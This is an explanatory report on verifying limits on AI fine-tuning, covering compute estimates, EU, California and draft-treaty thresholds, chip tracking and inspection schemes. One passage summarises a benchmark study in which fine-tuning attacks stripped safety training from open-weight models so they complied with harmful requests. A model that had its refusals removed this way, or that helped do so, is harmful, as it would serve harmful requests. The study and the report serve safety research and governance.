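# Hardware-Based and Model-Based Verification of Limits on AI Fine-Tuning

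## Fine-tuning, what it costs, and the two things a verifier can check

Verification of limits on AI fine-tuning means checking whether a party that agreed not to train an existing AI model further, or to train it only up to a cap, has kept to the agreement. In hardware-based verification, an inspector examines computer chips to try to establish what they did. In model-based verification, the inspector examines the model to try to establish whether it is unchanged or has changed only as the agreement allows. The field is young, and much of it exists as designs and prototypes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the technologies they survey have yet to be built or stress-tested.

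### What fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token through multiplications and additions that use the weights. Running the model with its weights fixed is called inference. Training is the process that sets the weights. The software runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps a great many times.

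Developers first pre-train a model on trillions of tokens of general text. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the next stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. Kaplan also notes that pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for common limits, does not depend on this later stage. A limit on fine-tuning therefore needs a separate check.

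Post-training is all training after pre-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on judgments of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a math problem or a coding task. All three count as fine-tuning here, whether the original developer or someone else who has downloaded the weights does the training.

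Where the change ends up matters more to a verifier. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the file. Adapter-based fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) write the change to one block of weights as Δ = W\* − W₀, the new weights minus the old, and describe LoRA as the case in which Δ has a low rank r. A matrix of rank r is the sum of r matrices, each the product of one column and one row. A 4,096 by 4,096 block has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 change to it takes 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers to write down, about 0.4% as many.

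So an adapter can be stored in a small separate file, leaving the original model file unchanged. An inspector who checks only the original file will find no sign of the fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning, unlike the other methods, trains the model on its own scored attempts instead of on example answers. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The update can change the full weights or an adapter.

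### The cost rule and the small case

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a model with N weights and D training tokens the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes another 2N to compute how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and 2N more to compute how it depends on each weight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same convention and defines N as the number of active parameters. In a model that routes each token through only part of the network, N is the size of that part.

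Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (4.2e19) under the rule. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard data-center AI chip, might deliver 4e14 useful FLOP per second, so one chip would need 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours. An adapter run takes less compute because it skips most of the last 2N FLOP per token. It needs roughly 4ND, or 19 hours on the same chip.

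The figure of 4e14 is somewhat high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak of an H100-class chip at 9.89e14 FLOP per second and assume that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning get 15–35% of it. At those rates, one chip would still finish the small case in 34 to 79 hours, and a single eight-chip server would finish it overnight.

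Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3e24 FLOP, 150,000 times as much. This is the ratio of the token counts, 15 trillion to 100 million, because N cancels out. Anyone who starts from finished weights does not have to repeat that computation.

A run of this size can matter a good deal. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the safety training of 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of up to 8 billion parameters. They used eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack that manipulated the model's internal representations, and searched over 40 settings for each model and attack. They then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 while lowering its result on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth.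 Earlier work that they cite removed refusals with only a few harmful examples. Runs much smaller than the small case are therefore also worth worrying about. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes two minutes on one H100.

### The large case

The large case is a reinforcement-learning run of 1e24 FLOP, about 24,000 times the small case. Ten thousand H100s, each running at 4e14 FLOP per second, would finish it in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

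Reinforcement learning needs a separate compute estimate because the model generates the text it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2N FLOP to generate each token and 6N to train on it, for a total of 8N, or 10N if the developer also runs a frozen reference copy of the model for comparison. At 8N, 1e24 FLOP is enough to generate and train on about 1.8 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) also counts the compute used to score the attempts, which is substantial when the grader is itself a large model. Generation and grading are both inference, so a good part of a large reinforcement-learning run is the same kind of computation as serving customers. This will matter for any method that tries to recognize training from outside.

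It also makes the run slow. Generation uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does, and Denain and Wu assume 5–20% of peak for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. On the same 10,000 chips, the large case would take 6 to 23 days under the first range and 12 days to almost four months under the second, instead of 2.9 days. The 2.9-day figure is best read as a lower bound on how long an inspector would have.

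| Run | Total FLOP | H100-hours at 4e14 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Small case: 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4.2e19 | 29 |
| Large case: reinforcement learning | 1e24 | 694,000 |
| Pre-training: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3e24 | 4.4 million |

Published figures show that runs near the small case are ordinary. Reasoning training for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under 1e20 FLOP, according to figures The Decoder reported from the research institute Epoch AI. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model, the reasoning phase took about 140,000 H100-hours and 1e23 FLOP, according to the same article. Those two numbers imply that the chips ran at about 20% of peak throughput, the top of Denain and Wu's first range.

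The evidence for the large case is less direct because labs mostly don't publish such numbers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 100,000 chip-hours on the H800, a variant of the H100, for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of that model's pre-training compute. At 5–20% of peak performance, this is between 2e22 and 7e22 FLOP, well short of 1e24. But the model dates from January 2025, and spending has grown a lot since then. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training and reinforcement learning alone, with o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all built on the base model of GPT-4o. In the sense used here, these were very large fine-tunes of an existing model. Lambert reproduces the same firm's estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's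 combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training shrank from 67% to 7%. These shares cover everything the two companies run, including failed experiments, so they do not give the size of any one run.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The large case, 1e24 FLOP, is a hundredth of that upper bound. A model trained with about 2.8e25 FLOP in total would reach it if fine-tuning took the same 3.75% share as in R1-Zero, and the current share is probably much higher. A run of 1e24 FLOP therefore looks realistic, even moderate, for a leading lab in late 2026.

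### Prover, verifier and commitment

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes verification as a relation between two parties, such as a company and its regulator or two states. The prover develops the AI system and wants to show that it has followed the rules. The verifier wants to find out whether the prover has, and may demand records or access. Shavit assumes a prover who might gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a prover who refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can.

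Who the prover is depends on what the verifier checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the prover is the operator of a computing cluster, who must show that no undeclared workload ran there. For Shang and colleagues, the prover is whoever fine-tuned the model and now holds the new weights. One company may be both, but a cloud provider can account for its chips while knowing little about its customers' models, and a company that rents its chips can still show that its model is intact.

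Neither kind of prover wants to hand over its weights, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The prover can instead give the verifier a cryptographic commitment. To make one, it runs the weights file and a secret random number through a hash function, which produces a string of perhaps 32 bytes. Shang and colleagues require the commitment to be binding, meaning that the prover cannot later produce different weights that fit the same string, and hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the weights. Registered weights are weights with a commitment on file with the verifier.

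A commitment to a model's weights shows whether they have changed, but not by how much. The hash stops matching whether one weight out of 70 billion changes or the whole model is retrained. If an agreement permits some fine-tuning, the verifier needs a proof about the change itself, for instance that its rank is at most 8. Shang and colleagues construct such proofs and acknowledge that they establish only the form of a change, so a model can pass and still behave badly.

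### Detecting and preventing

Nearly all work in this field aims to detect violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as ways to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations." The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists deterrence and confidence-building as further purposes, and notes that some of the technologies could also prevent violations. Prevention would require a chip that blocks forbidden jobs, or a model whose weights are hard to retrain.

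Shavit's scheme is designed to detect forbidden training runs after they happen. Inspectors examine records from a sample of chips to learn whether such a run took place in the past few months. A small fine-tuning run can finish in about a day. By the time inspectors find it, the altered weights may be in many places because, as Shavit concedes, people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Detection then allows only a penalty, which deters a prover only if it expects to be caught and has something to lose.

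### Chips on one side, a model on the other

A hardware check tests whether known chips did forbidden work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says computing power suits verification because frontier AI requires it, large installations are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can measure them. These reasons all depend on scale, so they weaken as the run shrinks. A data center with 10,000 H100s provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. The large case would occupy the whole data center for about three days. The small case would use about 0.01% of one day's chip-hours, and to find it by elimination, a verifier would have to account for nearly all the rest.

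Those other hours also contain much legitimate training. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The hardware doesn't reveal a run's purpose either. Shavit observes that harmful and beneficial training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

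Most proposals for hardware verification exclude the small case. Baker and colleagues consider only thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months use 2.9 million chip-hours, about four times as many as the large case at full speed and 100,000 times as many as the small case. Shavit's framework does not cover small-scale training, and Shavit lists fine-tuning existing large models among the dangers it does not address. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover post-training.

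A model check tests whether a given model is unchanged, and the size of the fine-tuning run hardly matters. If the verifier can examine the weights, a hash detects a two-minute full fine-tune as reliably as a two-month one. The verifier needs a reference fixed before any tampering because, in the UN board's judgment, the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are inadequate for verifying them to another party. The verifier also needs to know that the weights on file are the ones in use, with no adapter added. The result applies only to that model, so a prover can pass every test on the registered weights while keeping an altered copy on another machine.

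The two checks therefore miss different things. A clean hardware result covers only the chips on the inspector's list, for the period of the records. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. A clean model result covers only the weights the prover presented. Even together, the two results do not rule out an altered copy, since both would miss one that was made on an unlisted chip and never presented.

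How much this matters depends on where the weights are. For the related problem of monitoring a deployed model, Scher and Thiergart propose securing its weights so well that they cannot leave the data center, and monitoring that data center closely. Anyone fine-tuning the model would then have to do it inside the monitored data center, and the two checks together would nearly settle the question. These conditions no longer hold once a model's weights are openly released. Anyone with a copy and a suitable chip can then do a small fine-tuning run, but a large run still requires thousands of chips, so the hardware check remains mostly effective for large runs.

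## Rules that restrict fine-tuning and what each would have to prove

To verify a limit on fine-tuning, someone must first write it as a claim that evidence could support or refute. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this translation of policy goals into checkable claims as a separate task. Rules on fine-tuning could take at least four forms, and some of the resulting claims are much harder to establish than others.

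### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule forbids any change to a named model. A regulator might approve a set of weights after safety tests and require new tests before any alteration. If the rule covers only what the developer deploys, proving compliance means showing that the weights used to serve users matched the registered ones throughout the period, with no adapter attached. The verifier knows which machines to inspect and can compare a hash of their weights with the one on file. A stricter rule would forbid anyone to make an altered version at all. Proving compliance would then mean showing that no training run anywhere started from those weights, which checking the deployed copies cannot establish.

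A compute cap permits modification up to a stated number of FLOP. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the compute of every training run that started from the model or from one of its modified versions, the prover must show that

C₁ + C₂ + … ≤ C_max

The verifier can check each declared run against its token count and the model's size. Showing that the list is complete is harder, because the prover can lower its total by leaving out a run. The verifier therefore needs an independent upper limit on how much other computation the prover's chips could have done. The drafters also have to decide which compute counts. A quarter of the large case's compute goes to generating text, so under a rule that ignored generation it would count as 7.5e23 FLOP instead of 1e24. A rule that applied to each run separately would allow any number of runs just under the cap.

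Rules can also restrict the method, data or purpose of fine-tuning. A rule might allow supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, exclude data about pathogens, or permit only medical applications. The verifier must establish that the code and data it is shown produced the new weights and contain nothing forbidden, and that no further training followed. This requires access to material that companies guard closely. Purpose is the hardest to verify, since the same code and data can serve good or bad purposes. A drafter would do better to turn a purpose into a list of permitted data or techniques.

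Finally, a rule could limit how much the weights may change. The verifier must then establish that the change stays within a bound, such as a rank of at most 8 or a maximum change to any single weight. This is the most exact of the four claims, but it may also be the least connected to what the drafters care about, because nobody has a reliable way to convert the size of a weight change into a degree of danger. The rule also doesn't limit compute, since a very long training run could end with weights close to their starting values.

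### Europe's one-third test

Existing law uses compute to judge whether fine-tuning is significant. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

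A modifier who crosses that line may still fine-tune the model legally, but must document the change, summarize the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 1e25 FLOP, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk-assessment and security obligations.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. Under the 6ND rule, the model's size cancels out, and the test becomes a comparison of token counts. For a model of 70 billion parameters pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion further tokens, or 2.1e24 FLOP. The small case is one fifty-thousandth of that, and the large case, applied to this model, is less than half. The Commission expects few modifications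 to meet the test at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

A modifier who does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP otherwise. Our 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3e24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk presumption, so the fixed threshold would ordinarily be 3.3e22 FLOP. The large case uses 30 times that amount, so it would make a company a provider if the company could not estimate the original's compute, but not if it knew the figure.

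The one-third test applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that fine-tuning by the original provider remains part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A lab can therefore do any amount of reinforcement learning on its own base model without triggering the test, although its existing duties continue. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

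The test appears not to have changed in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Enforcement did change. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

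Regulators using these powers still start from what companies report. The modifier estimates its own compute from the hardware or the model's architecture and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. It also needs the other figure in the ratio, the original training compute, which the original developer may never have published. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. The guidelines are also not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

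### California's running total

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold by total training compute, whereas the EU uses a ratio. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 operations. That count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A lab therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. The definition arguably leaves open whether a company that makes a small modification to somebody else's frontier model also becomes a frontier developer.

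SB 53 doesn't cap anything either. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The state relies on developers to count their own operations, and backs this with penalties and whistleblower protections. The threshold is also high. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

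### A draft treaty with actual limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, has proposed outright limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's definition of a training run expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main text would forbid runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP.

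The articles add a stricter limit of 1e23 FLOP for post-training, which is defined to include any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The authors count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They argue that nobody can stop people from using such models but that a treaty could still prevent large modifications. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the limit allows about 240 billion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

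The table applies the three sets of rules to the two worked cases, taking the 70-billion-parameter model as the starting point each time.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Small case (4.2e19) | Large case (1e24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: modifier becomes provider | 2.1e24 for this model | 1/50,000 of threshold | about half of threshold |
| California: frontier model | 1e26, original training included | total of 6.3e24 | total of 7.3e24 |
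| Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 1e22 | 1/240 of threshold | 100 times threshold |
| Draft treaty: post-training ban | 1e23 | 1/2,400 of threshold | 10 times threshold |

None of these rules covers the small case, even though fine-tuning runs of that size or smaller can remove a model's safety training. The draft treaty excludes it by design, because the treaty's purpose is to stop models from becoming much more capable.

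The draft also restricts which methods developers can use in runs above 1e22 FLOP. Before a run starts, the developer must give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing and check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques. The technical body can later request copies of the model saved during and after training.

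Advance approval seems necessary at these sizes. A data center with 10,000 H100s, each delivering 4e14 FLOP per second, would pass the 1e22 threshold in 42 minutes and the post-training limit in about seven hours. Reinforcement learning would be slower, but an inspector who arrived a week later would probably still be too late to stop it.

To support its FLOP limits, the treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to find and move such groups. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues expect the rule to make forbidden runs "infeasibly slow" on unmonitored hardware, and estimate that 16 H100s would need around a week to reach 1e22 FLOP.

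The one-week estimate assumes that the chips run at their theoretical peak. At 4e14 FLOP per second each, they would take 18 days. The same 16 chips would need about five years for the large case, which looks infeasible. But they would reach the post-training limit of 1e23 FLOP in six months, or in ten weeks at peak speed, which a patient violator might accept. The hardware limit therefore protects much better against a run of 1e24 FLOP than against one just over 1e23, and it offers no protection against the small case, which 16 chips would finish in two hours.

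The paper describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold would be ten times too loose in a little over two years. The draft therefore lets the technical body adjust the thresholds and bans research into better training algorithms. That ban would need its own verification effort.

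### How much certainty is enough

A compute cap and a ban on making altered copies both require the prover to show that something did not happen. A company can prove it did a training run by producing the records and the resulting weights. To show it did no other run, it would have to account for every place and time another run could have happened. No inspection system does this, so the parties to an agreement must decide how much doubt they will accept.

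The longest experience with that decision comes from nuclear arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

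The value of an inspection also depends on how much suspicion there was beforehand. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret forbidden run, and its monitoring would catch nine in ten such runs and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance falls to about 1%. If the monitoring would catch only half of such runs, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it would catch one in a hundred, the chance stays close to 10%. For a run as small as 4.2e19 FLOP, chip monitoring is likely to be near the one-in-a-hundred end of this range.

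*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), separates two nuclear models that writers on AI often blend. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programs inside countries. Treaties between states set their own terms, which range from intrusive inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to entirely remote sensors under the test-ban system. The agency's standard is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It tolerates some uncertainty about small amounts and tries to detect the loss of enough material for a weapon before anyone can build one.

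A fine-tuning agreement could copy this by naming a run size, a probability of detection and a deadline. The comparison fits less well for the deadline, because diverted plutonium still has to be made into a bomb, which gives inspectors some time, whereas a fine-tuned model is ready to use when training ends. Daley makes the same point about large runs, arguing that detection after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning, and therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity.

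The evidence that reassures a verifier can also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its chips or how a lab organizes its training. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand stricter proof, and stricter proof requires more access. Opponents of a nuclear test ban exploited a real weakness in this way. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, and they emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard such concealment would be to carry out. The draft treaty's demand to see all code and data above 1e22 FLOP would raise the same problem, which is one reason to prefer rules that a verifier can check without reading the training data.

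Daley concludes that "We will not prove the negative" and proposes aiming to detect consequential cheating early enough to respond. That standard is reasonable for large runs, which take days or weeks on thousands of chips, but much harder to apply to small ones. A government that considers a stripped safety filter consequential would need either a near-complete account of every chip or a rule about which weights a company may deploy, because the verifier can ask for positive proof of compliance with such a rule.

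## Counting chips and accounting for the hours they run

One way to show that a forbidden training run did not happen is to account for what the chips were doing instead. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The verifier locates the prover's AI chips and makes sure they stay where they are. The prover keeps a register of everything the chips run, and the verifier checks the entries. The prover then argues that the chip-hours not explained by verified entries are too few for a violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or in the near future.

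### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, which could start soon, each country reports which data centers house AI chips and how many. Inspectors visit to check for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras and perimeter controls are used to detect removals between visits. Existing chips are hard to count because there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Shavit proposed following each chip from the factory to its owner and recording its serial number in a directory, with the last holder responsible for any chip that goes missing on the way.

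Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. From a distance, AI chips look much like other computers, and one training run can be split across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but the large case needs only 10,000 to finish in about three days.

A chip could also report its own location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a congested network also causes delay. The check also relies on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart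 doubt that current chips would keep their keys safe from a capable government.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, assessed such checks in September 2026 as a way to catch chip smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends a centralized ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, explained why in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

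CSET is still fairly cautious about location checks. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It calls the cost feasible but non-trivial. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had been more optimistic. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

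The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips. In mid-November 2026, it was moving through Congress as part of the annual defense bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that including the act in that bill is inhibiting debate.

Export officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in. Compute accounting requires confirming that the chip is still in a particular building, under the cameras. Pings alone are too coarse for that, and they don't show what the chip has been doing.

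A miscount matters as much as a false entry in the register. If a prover declares 10,000 chips and has another 100 elsewhere, the verifier misses about 1% of the computing power before it checks any workloads. The real gap may be much larger. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were about as fast as H100s, 1% of them working together could complete the large case in under a week.

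### Shavit's logged snapshots

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find out what they did. Much of the work on this problem stems from Shavit's 2023 scheme. In that scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, copies the model weights in its memory to storage, and records a hash of the copy. The random timing keeps the operator from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot. The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights.

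Inspectors then take a random sample of chips, check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. For every hash, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors re-run parts of the transcript to check whether it is genuine, using a cluster that both sides trust so that the operator's data stays secret.

Shavit worked out how many chips they would have to inspect. Suppose the rule forbids runs above H FLOP, and the verifier wants to catch a violation with probability p within T_m days of its end. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and the run lasts T days. The number of chips to inspect in each period of T_m days is

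s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

Here q is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could have done H FLOP in T days. The term 1 − e^(−f·T_m) is the probability that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence, and the logarithms convert that chance into the number of draws needed to find one such chip with probability p.

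A snapshot is incriminating only if the run had already passed H when the chip saved it, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. To catch the large case, H has to be 5e23 FLOP. Shavit's example uses one snapshot every ten days, 30-day periods, a 90% detection probability and a run spread over a year, with each H100 delivering 1e15 FLOP per second. With these values, q is about 0.16% for an operator with 10,000 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,500 chips a year, or 125 a month.

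That is a lot of work for one operator, but it assumes a violator who uses only a few chips for a long time. If the operator put all 10,000 chips on the run and finished in three days, each chip would have about a 13% chance of saving a snapshot in the second half, so inspecting 16 chips would be enough.

The number of inspections needed falls as the runs to be detected get larger, and rises with the number of chips. Shavit estimated in 2023 that finding any run of 1e25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280.

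The small case takes 29 chip-hours. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, the run has only an 11% chance of leaving a snapshot on any chip, so inspectors who examined every chip would still miss it about nine times out of ten. To raise the chance of detection to 90%, each chip would have to save about two snapshots a day, and inspectors would still have to check nearly all the chips.

An operator might report one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. A fine-tune starts from already trained weights, so its transcript would have to include the original training run. The original developer could supply this, but a company that downloaded the model could not.

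The other problem is that operators using reinforcement learning cannot commit to all their training data before a run begins, because much of it is generated during the run. Shavit suggests such commitments because they would make a false transcript harder to construct. Shavit leaves this problem open, along with the larger one of proving that a transcript is authentic.

Later work has changed the scheme in two main ways. Shavit could not find a reliable way to separate model training from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling, and so let operators exempt some of their chips, which means the guarantee covers only the chips they submit to monitoring. Compute accounting removes the exemption by requiring an explanation for every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart also plan for a government that holds the chips and might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They therefore rely less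 on firmware and more on inspectors, partial re-runs of declared workloads, and measurements from outside the chip.

### What goes into the register

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published a detailed design for a register that would let AI companies prove they are slowing down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every workload in a database, along with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window.

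The other details depend on the kind of work. For research and development, the company records the job's owner, its code and datasets, and any further jobs it started. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens, the account that made the request and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps these records separately for customers and for its own staff. Monitoring, where one model checks another's traffic for misuse, has its own category.

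The company then sorts the workloads by whether they make its models more capable, using AI and human reviewers, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to misuse classifiers and 4% to other research. A further 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. A third-party auditor checks the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into confirming that the compute the auditor can see matches the declared allocation and confirming that the company has no other compute.

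An auditor could learn little about fine-tuning from these totals. A supervised fine-tune would be one research job among thousands. A reinforcement-learning run would be split between two categories, because Dean and Larsen count the model's generated attempts as internal inference and other training work as research. To check a cap on fine-tuning, an auditor would have to reconstruct the run from the links between jobs in the database. The forum post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expresses doubt that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would be enough on their own.

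Dean and Larsen would add descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random from the research that the company says does not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. At a company with 10,000 H100s and the allocation in the example, this category would use about 134,000 chip-hours every two weeks. A small fine-tune hidden there would have a 0.7% chance of being in the sample. A run of 1e23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on post-training, would use half the category's chip-hours and would almost certainly be drawn, while the large case would need more chip-hours than the category contains.

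A company might also break a large job into small entries, each below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this.

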